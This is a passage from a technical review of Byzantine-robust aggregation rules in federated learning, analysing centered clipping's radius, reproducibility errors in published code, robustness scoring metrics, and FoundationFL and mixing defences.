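The clipping radius of centered clipping is the clearest case of a single parameter that can decide a result. Suppose each update is one number. Fifteen honest clients send 1, and five Byzantine clients send −100, as they would under IPM with ε = 100. The server starts from the previous round's result, which was also 1.

The honest updates equal this starting point, so they don't move it. Each Byzantine update differs from it by −101, which the server shortens to −τ if τ is below 101. The new result is 1 − 5τ/20, or 1 − τ/4.

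The next round starts from this shifted result. The honest clients pull it back while the attackers keep pushing it away, and the two effects balance when 15 times the displacement equals 5τ. The displacement therefore settles at τ/3, provided the Byzantine updates are still far enough away for the server to clip them.

| Radius τ | Result after one round | Result after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
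| 1,000 | −24.25 | −24.25 |
| 100 | −24 | −24.25 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.967 |

The plain mean of the 20 updates is also −24.25, so a radius of 100 gives almost no protection here. A radius of 10 prevents most of the displacement, but the result still has the wrong sign and the model gets worse. Only a radius below 3, which is three times the length of an honest update, keeps the right sign in the long run.

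A tiny radius slows progress. If the server started from 0 with τ = 0.1, it would also clip the honest updates, and the result would rise by only 0.05 per round. Reaching 0.9 would take 18 rounds, and by then the correct answer would probably have changed.

If f of the n clients are Byzantine, the limit on the radius is (n − f)/f times the honest length. With 20 clients, the limit falls from 3 to 1.5 times that length as f rises from 5 to 8. Centered clipping doesn't take f as an input, but choosing a safe radius still requires guessing f.

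### Why did centered clipping fail?

In Li and colleagues' tests, centered clipping usually ended near 10% accuracy under strong IPM and noise attacks, although clipping is meant to limit such large updates. They started clipping from the previous round's result, as the rule's designers recommend, but the paper does not report the clipping radius, number of passes or momentum.

The clipping radius τ was probably so large that ordinary updates passed through unchanged. If every update is within τ of the starting point, centered clipping clips nothing and returns the plain mean. On MNIST, the plain mean reached more than 20% accuracy in 17 of the 28 settings, and in all 17 the accuracy with centered clipping was within 0.03 percentage points of it.

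Another clue is that centered clipping reached only 0.79% accuracy under strong IPM on IID MNIST with FedSGD, where random guessing would give about 10%. To score so far below chance, a model must have been trained away from the right answers, which happens if the server keeps moving it in the wrong direction. Clipping may well have limited the attack in that run, but not enough to stop it from reversing the update.

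Karimireddy and colleagues originally set the radius τ to 100 without momentum and to 100(1 − β) with momentum, which gives 10 for β = 0.9 and 1 for β = 0.99. With 5 of 25 clients Byzantine, the long-run displacement is at most τ/4, so this bound falls from 25 to 2.5 and then to 0.25. Anyone who copied the radius of 100 but left out the momentum would allow attackers up to 100 times as much displacement.

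They also tested clipping radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and called the rule "very stable". But the attacks in their main tests were mostly small. For IPM they used ε = 0.1 with 11 of 25 clients Byzantine, which leaves the plain mean pointing in the right direction but about half as long as it should be. With a radius of 1,000, centered clipping probably worked only because it was equivalent to the plain mean, which withstands this attack.

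In a separate test, four of ten clients sent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 million. Centered clipping with τ = 100 withstood this easily, even without momentum. The noise averaged zero, so its effects largely cancelled over many rounds. Li and colleagues' noise had a mean and variance of 0.1 in every coordinate, so about 30% of its length always pointed the same way. Clipping shortens such a vector but doesn't remove this constant push, which would explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

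The code of Blades, a later library with the same lead author as the 2023 study, gives some idea of what the missing numbers might have been, though nothing shows that the study used this code. In Blades' fedlib code, centered clipping makes five passes with a default radius of 5, but the library's *fedlib.aggregators.Centeredclipping* page gives the default as 10. With 5 of 20 clients Byzantine, five passes are enough to bring the displacement close to τ/3 in a single round. Strong IPM could then reverse any honest mean shorter than about 1.7 if the radius is 5, or about 3.3 if it is 10.

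The scale of the updates matters as much as the radius. Under FedAvg, the updates shrink along with the learning rate. When the learning rate in Li and colleagues' experiments fell from 0.1 to 0.025, a fixed radius became about four times as loose relative to the updates.

Copying a radius from one benchmark to another is therefore risky. Zhang and colleagues also start clipping from the previous result and use momentum of 0.9, but leave the radius to the configuration files. In their paper's algorithm, clients send the change in the model even under FedSGD. At a learning rate of 0.01, this change is about a hundredth of the gradient, so the original radius of 100 would be far too loose. In their untargeted tests, centered clipping did only four to five points better than the plain mean on each dataset, which is consistent with a loose radius but doesn't prove it.

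The most likely explanation for Li and colleagues' result is a clipping radius that was too large, probably used without momentum. The number of attackers is a less likely explanation, because a single Byzantine client among 20 also did serious damage. But a large radius doesn't explain everything, because a rule that clipped nothing should have matched the plain mean. Under label flipping on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, centered clipping reached 23.1% accuracy and the mean reached 75.9%.

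The proof for centered clipping would not have ruled out the failure either. When at most 10% of clients are Byzantine, it limits the squared error to 4,000δρ² after enough passes, where δ is the Byzantine fraction and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At δ = 0.1, this limit still allows an error of 20ρ.

### What happens if f is wrong?

Underestimating f can badly distort the result. In the example with fifteen updates of 1 and five of −100, a trimmed mean that drops five values from each end returns 1. With f set to 4, the twelve remaining values include one Byzantine value, and the result is −7.4. Multi-Krum fails in a similar way if it averages n − f updates. With f = 4 it averages sixteen, so it has to include at least one Byzantine update, and it returns −5.3.

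Overestimating f is usually safer, but it can make Krum slightly easier to attack. Suppose the five Byzantine clients send identical vectors. If the server correctly sets f = 5, a calculation like the earlier one for ALIE shows that Krum accepts these vectors up to a distance from the honest mean of about 1.4 times that of a typical honest update. If the server sets f = 8, Krum counts fewer neighbours and the limit rises to about 1.5 times.

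These calculations cover simple cases. None of the four studies by Karimireddy, Li, Zhang, Dao and their colleagues deliberately gave a rule the wrong f in a full training run, so they don't show how much a realistic mistake would reduce accuracy.

Dao and colleagues' results show how much a rule can gain from being given f, the number of malicious updates in each round. They set Multi-Krum to remove exactly f updates per round, and on CIFAR-10 it was the best detector they tested. About 83% of the updates it removed were malicious, and it caught about 83% of all malicious updates. The two figures are equal because it removed as many updates as there were malicious ones.

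Multi-Krum also had a false-alarm rate of 0% in rounds without attackers, compared with 39.3% for FLAME and 25.6% for DeepSight. The 0% rate was guaranteed, because the server was given f = 0 in those rounds and therefore removed no clients.

A real server would have trouble matching this even if it knew the total number of attackers. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew 10 clients at random each round, so each round had one attacker on average. A server that always assumed f = 1 would be right in only 41% of rounds, because 33% would have no attackers and 26% would have at least two.

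### Mistakes in papers and code

Published settings don't always reproduce published results. Khan and colleagues could not reach one published accuracy with the reported learning rate and had to use one ten times as large. A change of that size could easily alter a ranking, especially for rules that already learn slowly.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe ALIE inconsistently. In the main text, 5 of the 25 clients run this attack, but in the appendix 11 do, with z ≈ 1.06. The ALIE formula gives a z of about 0.25 for 5 attackers and 1.07 for 11, so two people could both follow the paper when repeating the experiment, yet one could use an attack four times as strong as the other's.

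Formulas in papers contain errors too. Zhang and colleagues' printed algorithm and Dao and colleagues' formula both subtract the average change from the global model when they should add it. Implementing either as printed would train the model backwards. The models in both studies learned normally, so the code must differ from the printed formulas. Zhang and colleagues also define IPM with the sum of the honest updates instead of their mean. If their code did the same, the attack would be 16 times as strong with 4 of 20 clients Byzantine.

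Zhang and colleagues found that other papers confuse FedAvg with FedOpt. In their terminology, FedAvg clients send complete models, while FedOpt clients send only the changes. The confusion is harmless for some rules. With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, the plain mean, Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all give the same new model either way, because adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the output.

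Cosine clustering and norm clipping can behave differently on complete models than on client updates. For example, two complete models can point in almost the same direction even when the clients changed them in opposite ways. A reader who implemented the algorithm named in the paper could therefore get quite different results.

Sometimes settings from another experiment don't work at all. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, has no CIFAR-10 results in Zhang and colleagues' study because its settings caused runtime errors. This doesn't show how FoolsGold would rank with suitable settings.

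Dao and colleagues looked at the official code for several backdoor attacks and found errors in some of it:

- **A3FL**, which optimises the trigger that activates the backdoor, limited its altered images to values between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues say the inputs should lie between 0 and 1, and the attack became much less effective when they corrected this.
- **3DFed**, which tries to evade detection, came with a faulty version of the DeepSight defence. The error made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates.
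- **Neurotoxin**, which is designed to make backdoors last longer, used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

The correction to A3FL depends on how A3FL's code prepares the images. Another common method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives CIFAR-10 pixels a range of about −2 to 2. If the code used that method, the original limit would be reasonable.

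All three errors would tend to make the attack look stronger, though Dao and colleagues report the effect on attack success only for A3FL. Their review covers backdoors, so we can't tell from it how common such errors are in code for untargeted attacks such as ALIE and IPM.

Dao and colleagues also failed to confirm a published result for reasons unrelated to bugs. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client plants one part of the trigger. In the original tests, this was more effective than having every attacker plant the same complete trigger, but Dao and colleagues found it less effective. The original tests had all the attackers take part in the same rounds, while Dao and colleagues' server selected clients at random. When they also put all the attackers in the same rounds, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer.

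### The same settings or the same chance to tune?

Giving every rule the same settings is one way to make a comparison fair. It takes little compute, and nobody can favour a rule by tuning it harder than the others. But the shared learning rate is often one that works well for the plain mean, which helps rules that behave like the mean.

Shared settings also help rules that adjust themselves. ClippedClustering's threshold is a running median that adapts to the scale of the updates, while centered clipping uses a fixed radius. In the one-number example, the median length is 1, and centered clipping with that radius would have kept the right sign. Li and colleagues didn't test centered clipping with the median as its radius, so some of ClippedClustering's lead over it may come from the automatic threshold rather than from clustering.

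The alternative is to give every rule the same tuning budget, such as 20 training runs. The experimenter would then have a good chance of finding a suitable radius for centered clipping. But an equal budget favours rules with few settings. The coordinate-wise median has none, so the experimenter could spend all 20 runs on the learning rate. A rule with three settings needs 27 runs to try every combination of three values for each, even with the learning rate fixed.

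An experimenter who tunes a rule for the highest accuracy under the test attack uses information that a real server doesn't have. Karimireddy and colleagues raise this objection to SAFEGUARD, a defence that tracks clients over several rounds. Its designers set two of its parameters to 1 and 2 against one attack and to 2 and 7 against another. An attacker could wait until the server had chosen its settings and then switch attacks.

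A server could realistically tune its settings in a simulation before deployment, using public data and several kinds of attack. But the simulated updates may be longer or shorter than the real ones, which is a particular problem for a fixed clipping radius. The server could also adjust its settings during training, but then attackers could influence the updates or accuracies used for the adjustment.

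For an operator choosing a rule, a test is more useful if the experimenter fixes the settings before seeing the test attacks. Tuning each rule against each attack estimates the best the rule could do, which is useful for research but overstates the performance an operator can expect. The overstatement is probably largest for rules with a sensitive setting, such as a clipping radius.

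## How should robustness be scored, and does the score change the ranking?

A test of robust aggregators produces one accuracy curve for every combination of rule and attack. To rank the rules, the experimenter has to reduce each curve to a number and then combine each rule's numbers across attacks. How each step is done can change the ranking, even when every rule has the same settings.

### The scores in use

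Let aₖ(t) be a rule's test accuracy after round t under attack k, and a₀(t) its accuracy without an attack. Training ends at round T, there are K attacks, and b is the plain mean's final accuracy without an attack.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | aₖ(T) |
| Best accuracy during training | max over t of aₖ(t) |
| Drop from the rule's own clean accuracy | a₀(T) − aₖ(T) |
| Negative impact | max(0, b − aₖ(T)) |
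| Average over attacks | (a₁(T) + … + a_K(T))/K |
| Worst-case accuracy | min over k of aₖ(T) |
| ByzFL's worst-case score | min over k of (max over t of aₖ(t)) |
| TFLlib's mean degradation | mean of a₀(t) − aₖ(t) over the last 10% of rounds |
| TFLlib's spread | standard deviation of the same differences |

Zhao and colleagues use the negative impact, which measures every rule against the same baseline. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed the last two scores for TFLlib, their framework for testing attacks. They argue that a single round is poor evidence because an attacked model can change a lot from one round to the next.

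Suppose a rule reaches 80% accuracy without an attack, but under attack its accuracy alternates between 70% and 40%. Its final accuracy is 70% or 40%, depending on when training stops, and its best accuracy is at least 70%. TFLlib's scores, a mean accuracy loss of 25 points and a spread of 15, describe the run much better.

Chen and colleagues print the formula only for backdoors, where the attack's success rate replaces the accuracy loss. The formula has a small error. With 100 rounds, it adds up the 11 values from rounds 90 to 100 but divides by 10, so an attack that always succeeded would score 110%. They also call the spread a variance, although the formula takes a square root.

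### One set of results, several winners

Li and colleagues' results for FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of score matters. These are almost certainly final accuracies, because one value elsewhere in the same table is 0.79%, far below what an untrained model would get. The averages and minimums cover the study's six attack settings, in percent:

| Rule | Average | Worst case | Most harmful attack |
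|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedClustering | 75.8 | 63.1 | label flipping |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 65.0 | strong IPM |
| Trimmed mean | 71.4 | 61.1 | strong IPM |
| Krum | 69.5 | 54.5 | weak IPM |

ClippedClustering has the best average by 3.3 points, but the median has the best worst case by 1.9 points. ClippedClustering stays above 77% under five of the attacks but falls to 63.1% under label flipping. The median does not exceed 77% under strong IPM, sign flipping or noise.

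The worst case depends heavily on which attacks are in the suite. Leaving out a single attack can put any of these four rules first:

| Attack left out | Best worst case | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | median, 65.0 | ClippedClustering, 63.1 |
| Label flipping | ClippedClustering, 77.7 | median, 65.0 |
| Strong IPM | trimmed mean, 66.5 | median, 66.4 |
| Weak IPM | Krum, 70.4 | AutoGM, 69.1 |

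ClippedClustering has the best average whichever attack is left out, so the average is the more stable score here. But the average also depends on the suite, because IPM appears at two strengths and so counts for a third of the score. If the two IPM results counted as one attack, ClippedClustering's lead over the median would shrink from 3.3 points to 1.4.

An average is the right score for an operator who expects all attacks to be equally likely, while the worst case suits one who expects the attacker to know the rule and pick the best attack against it. Real operators are probably somewhere in between. If the other five attacks are equally likely, the median has the higher expected accuracy once label flipping makes up more than about 32% of attacks. A share that high is quite possible, since label flipping requires no access to the training software.

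A worst-case score also reflects only one attack. With FedSGD on the same data, ClippedClustering kept at least 73.9% under five attacks but fell to 10% under ALIE. The geometric median therefore has the best worst case, at 22.6%, although it did worse than ClippedClustering under the other five attacks. Neither rule would be safe if ALIE were a real threat, and ClippedClustering would clearly be better if it weren't.

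ClippedClustering ranks first in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, split and algorithm when scored by average, and in five when scored by worst case. It does well under both scores, but its lead is less consistent under worst-case scoring.

### Is a two-point gap large enough to trust?

Li and colleagues report one accuracy per rule and attack, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. These results are not enough to trust the median's 1.9-point lead in the worst case.

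The table gives some idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. Without attackers, the trimmed mean probably trimmed nothing, so it should have trained the same model as the plain mean, but their accuracies were 80.8% and 80.2%. Runs under attack may vary more. If centered clipping clipped nothing under weak IPM, it was also the same procedure as the plain mean, but their accuracies were 77.8% and 76.2%, a difference of 1.6 points.

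Suppose repeated runs of the same test had a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a gap of 1.9 could easily be chance. With three runs each, the number in González and colleagues' sample configuration for ByzFL, that standard deviation would fall to 0.8. ClippedClustering's 3.3-point lead in the average is more reliable because each average combines six runs, so the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6.

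Taking the minimum of noisy results also biases the score downward. If six attacks were equally harmful and each result had a standard deviation of one point, the lowest result would on average be 1.3 points below the true accuracy. Averaging repeated runs of each attack before taking the minimum can reduce this bias.

TFLlib's spread measures how much accuracy fluctuates near the end of one run. It can't replace repeated runs, because a run can settle at a steady value that a different random seed would not reproduce.

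### Why a small drop can be misleading

Measuring the drop from each rule's own clean accuracy puts Krum first:

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Average drop from own clean accuracy | Average negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.0 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 |

Krum loses little accuracy under attack partly because it has already lost about eight points when there is no attack. Three of the six attacks raised its accuracy, with the largest gain, 3.5 points, under ALIE, and these gains reduce its average drop.

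The problem is worse on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. The median reached 10% accuracy without an attack and about 10% under every attack, so its average drop is zero. By this score it is perfectly robust, although the model learned nothing. ClippedClustering scores worse because it started at 76.8% and dropped by 36 points on average.

The negative impact avoids this by using the plain mean's clean accuracy as the baseline for every rule. In the table above, it ranks the rules in the same order as average accuracy because no attacked model did better than the baseline. If one had, it would have been scored as zero, and the improvement would not have shown.

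The drop is still useful when the experimenter reports it together with the clean accuracy, because the two separate the cost of the rule from the damage done by the attack:

b − aₖ(T) = (b − a₀(T)) + (a₀(T) − aₖ(T))

Krum's average loss of 10.7 points consists of 8.2 points from the rule itself and 2.5 from the attacks. The median's loss comes entirely from the attacks. TFLlib's mean degradation also measures the drop from an unattacked run, so anyone who applies it to robust aggregators should report clean accuracy as well.

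### Best accuracy and the choice of test data

ByzFL calculates its worst-case score by recording the highest test accuracy across rounds under each attack, then taking the lowest of these values. González and colleagues argue that taking the lowest value is fairer than testing one attack, because a rule may do well against the attack it was designed for and badly against others. That is a good reason to use the lowest value across attacks, but not to use the highest accuracy across rounds.

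If a model reached 70% accuracy in round 200 and then fell to 10%, its best accuracy would still be 70%. A server could benefit from that peak only by recognising it and keeping a copy of the model. To recognise the peak, it would need clean data to measure accuracy during training, and many robust aggregators are meant for servers that have none.

Scoring rules by their best accuracy also favours those whose accuracy fluctuates. González and colleagues' sample configuration trains for 800 steps and evaluates the model every 50, which gives about 16 measurements. If accuracy fluctuated around a constant level with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 16 independent measurements would be about 3.5 points above that level on average. A rule that stayed steady at the same level would not get this increase in its score.

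Choosing the best round by test accuracy is a mild form of training on the test data. The usual remedy is to hold out a validation set, choose the round with the highest validation accuracy, and report that round's test accuracy.

According to the PyPI page *ByzFL Library*, the early version 0.0.2 of ByzFL let users reserve part of the training set for validation and choose whether to compute test accuracy. A separate script chose the best hyperparameters and drew the summary charts. The later sample configuration has no setting for a validation set, and the ByzFL paper defines the worst-case score by maximum test accuracy. A user who also picks learning rates or clipping radii by this score would be tuning on the test data.

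### Accuracy can stay high while the loss explodes

All the scores so far use accuracy, so they would not show the damage in Li and colleagues' run on non-IID MNIST with 15% of the clients Byzantine. Accuracy stayed at 92%, but the loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) diverged, reaching the plotting limit of 100,000 after 4,000 of the 6,000 rounds.

This can happen because a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The usual loss for an image with true class y is

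log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_y

where zⱼ is the score for class j. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the second class is correct. The model picks the first class, and the loss is about 1.4. If an attack multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the model still picks the first class, but the loss rises to 1,000. The loss on correctly classified images falls towards zero, so a small share of mistakes can dominate the average.

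If the 92% of images the model classified correctly added almost nothing to the total loss, the other 8% must have had an average loss of at least 1.25 million.

A user who needs only the most likely digit might not notice this problem. But a hospital that uses a model's probabilities to decide which patients need a second examination would get values close to 0% or 100%, even when the model is wrong. An experimenter can easily detect it by recording test loss along with accuracy.

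### Accuracy for individual classes

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Khan and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, with and without the Stat-Opt attack. They then repeated the test after removing 90% of the images of every class except class 0, which shows aeroplanes. The last row of this table follows from their figures:

| Accuracy (%) | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, attack |
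|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.8 | 42.7 | 68 | 48 |
| Mean of the ten classes | 70.8 | 42.7 | 52 | 27 |
| Class 0 | 75.8 | 17.3 | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| Average of the other nine | 70.3 | 45.5 | 48 | 23 |

The attacked model's overall accuracy was higher on imbalanced data (48%) than on balanced data (42.7%), but the mean of its class accuracies was much lower on imbalanced data, at 27%. Overall accuracy rose because aeroplanes made up just over half of the imbalanced images, and accuracy on them held up fairly well under attack. The other classes lost about half their accuracy.

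(The attacked figures don't quite agree with each other. If the test images have the same imbalance as the training images, the class accuracies give an overall accuracy of about 45%, not 48%. The unattacked figures match.)

Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks affect dominant classes less. The imbalanced test supports this, but it has only one dominant class. Classes can also differ greatly in how much attacks affect them for reasons unrelated to frequency. In the balanced test, aeroplanes lost 58.5 points while the other classes lost about 25 on average. Repeating the imbalanced test with a different dominant class would show whether the result holds more generally.

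### Accuracy for individual clients

Khan and colleagues also measured each client's accuracy on FEMNIST, where each client is one writer, again using the trimmed mean. Without an attack, global accuracy was 82%, and the clients' accuracies varied widely around it. Under the Stat-Opt attack, global accuracy was 66%, and most clients were below that.

When global accuracy pools all clients' test images, most clients can fall below it if clients with more images do better. Suppose one client has 400 test images and 75% accuracy, and four others each have 50 images and 45% accuracy. The pooled accuracy is 65%, although four of the five clients have a model that is wrong more often than right. Reporting the median client's accuracy, or the average accuracy of the worst tenth of clients, would reveal this.

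The differences were also large after repair with FedRecover, which raised global accuracy from 66% to 74%. FedRecover needs a list of malicious clients. When Khan and colleagues gave it a list that included half of the honest clients and missed half of the malicious ones, every client's accuracy ended below the 66% global accuracy measured before the repair.

### Do honest clients with unusual data pay for robustness?

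A robust rule can ignore an honest client whose update differs from the others. In the earlier example, four clients sent 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the server had to answer 0 because the 1 might have come from an attacker. If the 1 came from an honest client, perhaps the only hospital that treats a rare disease, that client has no influence on the result. The plain mean would have been 0.25, so the model would have learned something from that client.

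Pre-aggregation does not always help. González and colleagues recommend it because robust aggregators can treat honest updates as outliers when clients' data differ. With f = 1, nearest-neighbour mixing turns the four numbers into 0, 0, 0 and 1/3, and the trimmed mean still returns 0. The honest updates are more alike, but the unusual client still has no influence on the result.

Robust aggregators can fail to learn rare classes even when there is no attacker. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test, where some digits were more common than others, some aggregators learned only the two most common digits. The published result is overall accuracy, so it doesn't show the effect on individual clients.

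Detection methods can exclude honest clients entirely. When Khan and colleagues attacked FLDetector on Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD and 20% malicious clients, it removed 62% of the honest clients and missed 30% of the malicious ones. With FedAvg, it removed 6% of the honest clients but missed all the malicious ones. Khan and colleagues don't report whether the excluded honest clients had unusual data, so the exclusions may have been more or less random.

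The accuracies for individual clients don't show whether trimming hurt clients with unusual handwriting, because the test was not repeated with the plain mean. Those clients might have had low accuracy under any rule, and the attack may have hurt them more than the trimming did.

A direct test would train two models without attackers, one with the plain mean and one with the robust aggregator, and compare each client's accuracy under both. If clients whose updates are far from the average lose the most accuracy, the rule is sacrificing their accuracy to protect everyone. Repeating the comparison under attack would show whether these clients are still better off than with no defence. They probably are when the attack would otherwise reduce the model to random guessing. ByzFL's sample configuration already stores results for each client, so the test would need little extra work.

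## Do newer rules beat older ones with simple additions?

Most papers that propose a robust aggregator report that it beats the older ones. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) call this an arms race between attackers and defenders, and argue that a server can keep the trimmed mean or the median if it first adds some updates of its own. Pre-aggregation also keeps the old rule and improves its inputs.

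The case for new rules is that the old ones fail on uneven data and against newer attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed the first problem in two tests with non-IID data. In one, 20 honest clients trained on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. In the other, the classes were balanced, and 5 of 25 clients ran the mimic attack. The accuracies, in percent, were:

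| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | Mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |

With IID data, every rule reached at least 97% accuracy in the first test and 90% in the second, so the uneven data split caused most of the accuracy loss. Centered clipping stayed close to the plain mean in both tests, possibly because its radius was too large to clip much.

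### How FoundationFL works

Fang and colleagues' method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates in every round:

1. In each coordinate, the server finds the largest and smallest of the n values it received. These form two vectors, x_max and x_min.
2. It gives each client the score min(‖xᵢ − x_max‖, ‖xᵢ − x_min‖), the distance to the nearer of the two extremes.
3. It selects the client with the highest score and makes m copies of that client's update. By default, m is n/2.
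4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to all n + m updates.

With 100 clients, the selected update appears 51 times among 150 updates. In each coordinate, the median returns the selected client's value if it is in the middle half of the 100 received values, and roughly the nearest quartile otherwise. FoundationFL with the median is therefore close to a rule like Krum, which picks one client, but it limits how extreme each coordinate can be.

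The score is meant to avoid extreme updates, but it can favour an update that is very high in some coordinates and very low in others. Suppose three honest clients send (1, −3), (2, −2) and (3, −1), and an attacker sends (−4, 4). The coordinate-wise maximum and minimum are (3, 4) and (−4, −3). The attacker's update is 7 away from both, so it scores 7, while the best honest score is about 6.1. The server therefore adds two copies of the attacker's update. The median of the six vectors is (−1.5, 1.5), which points in the opposite direction to the honest updates. Without the copies, the median would have been (1.5, −1.5).

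A larger group limits the damage. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the attackers' updates and the 50 copies make up 70 of 150 updates, still a minority. But if the honest values are normally distributed and all 70 others lie on one side of them, the median moves by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 without the copies.

Fang and colleagues' own results suggest that the server sometimes selects an attacker. When the server used only the selected update on MNIST, the error rate rose to 0.91 under two of the seven attacks: the version of the Fang attack aimed at Krum and a backdoor attack with enlarged updates. With the trimmed mean or median applied afterwards, the error was at most 0.07 under both attacks, so the older rules provide much of the protection.

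Their convergence proof doesn't cover the actual method, because it assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from clean data, which the method doesn't have. They also assume that attackers can't see the synthetic updates, but they let attackers know the rule and every client's update, which is enough to calculate the synthetic ones. The tests include two attacks that they call adaptive, but neither is designed to make the selection step favor the attacker.

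### What the FoundationFL tests found

Fang and colleagues used six datasets with 20 to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. Besides the familiar image sets, these included HAR (phone-sensor records of human activities), Purchase (shopping records) and CelebA (photographs of faces, labelled as smiling or not). They also tested a harder split of MNIST in which each client had images of only four of the ten digits.

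This table shows error rates under the Trim attack, the Fang attack aimed at the trimmed mean and median. "Added" means the server used FoundationFL's synthetic updates.

| Dataset | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean, added | Median | Median, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| HAR | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
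| Purchase | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, four digits per client | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

With the synthetic updates, the attack raised the error by at most 0.06 on any dataset. These are large gains, but the Fang attack is named after this paper's lead author, and the paper doesn't test the new defence with an attack as thorough as the one that broke the old ones.

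The results depend on the kind of synthetic update. When the server instead drew random updates with the same mean and spread as the received ones, the trimmed mean's error under the Trim attack on MNIST rose from 0.27 to 0.91. Fang and colleagues also compared FoundationFL with GAS, an earlier addition that splits each update into pieces, applies the old rule to each piece, and uses the results to decide which clients to average. They did not compare it with nearest-neighbour mixing, bucketing or adaptive clipping, so the tests don't show that synthetic updates are the best addition.

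One test of the trimmed mean set f, the assumed number of malicious clients, too high. The server trimmed 30 values from each end although only 10 or 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. With the synthetic updates, the error on MNIST was at most 0.07 under all seven attacks. The test did not cover values of f that were too low.

### Why the Trim attack can hurt the mean less

On the four-digit split, the plain mean had an error of 0.13 under the Trim attack, compared with 0.42 for the trimmed mean and 0.58 for the median. The attackers had chosen their updates to shift the outputs of the other two rules.

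Suppose that in one coordinate 42 honest clients send 1 and 38 send −0.5. The honest mean is about 0.29, and the honest median is 1. If 20 attackers also send −0.5, then 58 of the 100 clients send that value, and the median drops to −0.5. The mean falls only to 0.13 and keeps the right sign. Very uneven data produce splits like this because some clients have examples of a digit and others have none.

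An attacker facing the mean would send different values. In the same example, 20 values of −5 would move the mean to −0.77 and leave the median at −0.5. On the standard MNIST split, the mean's error was 0.90 under the Gaussian noise, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks.

The fairest comparison is therefore between each rule's worst results. Across the seven attacks on the four-digit split, the worst error was 0.27 for the mean, 0.42 for the trimmed mean and 0.58 for the median. With synthetic updates, the worst error fell to 0.09 for the trimmed mean and 0.11 for the median.

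Even this comparison may make the mean look more robust than it is. Noise, Min-Max and Min-Sum barely affected the mean on the four-digit split, although they had ruined it on the milder one. More uneven data should not protect the mean from noise, so some other setting may have changed between the two tests.

### How much do mixing and bucketing add?

*Fixing by Mixing* directly compares two kinds of pre-aggregation. The researchers trained on MNIST with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 and made 4 of 17 clients (24%) Byzantine. The attacks were ALIE and IPM at tuned strengths, sign flipping, label flipping and mimic. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

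The scores are the highest test accuracies during training, which flatters unstable runs. In each cell, the first number is the result under the worst of the five attacks and the second is the average over all five, calculated from the published figures:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 / 34.2 | 36.1 / 55.9 | 70.1 / 84.3 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 / 81.3 | 39.8 / 74.0 | 75.3 / 86.9 |
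| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 / 42.7 | 42.8 / 62.8 | 75.2 / 86.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 / 60.1 | 42.8 / 62.8 | 79.0 / 86.9 |

Without attackers, the plain mean reached 98.0%.

Mixing raised the worst case by 17 to 60 points and nearly removed the differences between the rules. The four averages ranged from 34% to 81% without mixing and from 84% to 87% with it. In this setting, adding mixing mattered much more than the choice of base rule.

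Mixing did not help against every attack. The geometric median reached 92.0% under ALIE by itself and 81.3% with mixing. Mixing also requires the distance between every pair of updates, so the median, which is fast by itself, needs about as much computation as Krum when mixing is added.

Bucketing helped three of the rules but lowered the geometric median's worst-case result by 18 points. With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean gave identical results, which suggests that the server used groups of two. It would then have nine group averages, up to four of them corrupted, and trimming four from each end would leave only the middle one, which is the median.

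This was a hard setting for bucketing. In the paper that introduced it, Karimireddy and colleagues recommend keeping groups small enough that the share of corrupted groups stays within what the base rule can tolerate. For Krum, they require a share below a quarter, and four of nine is far above that.

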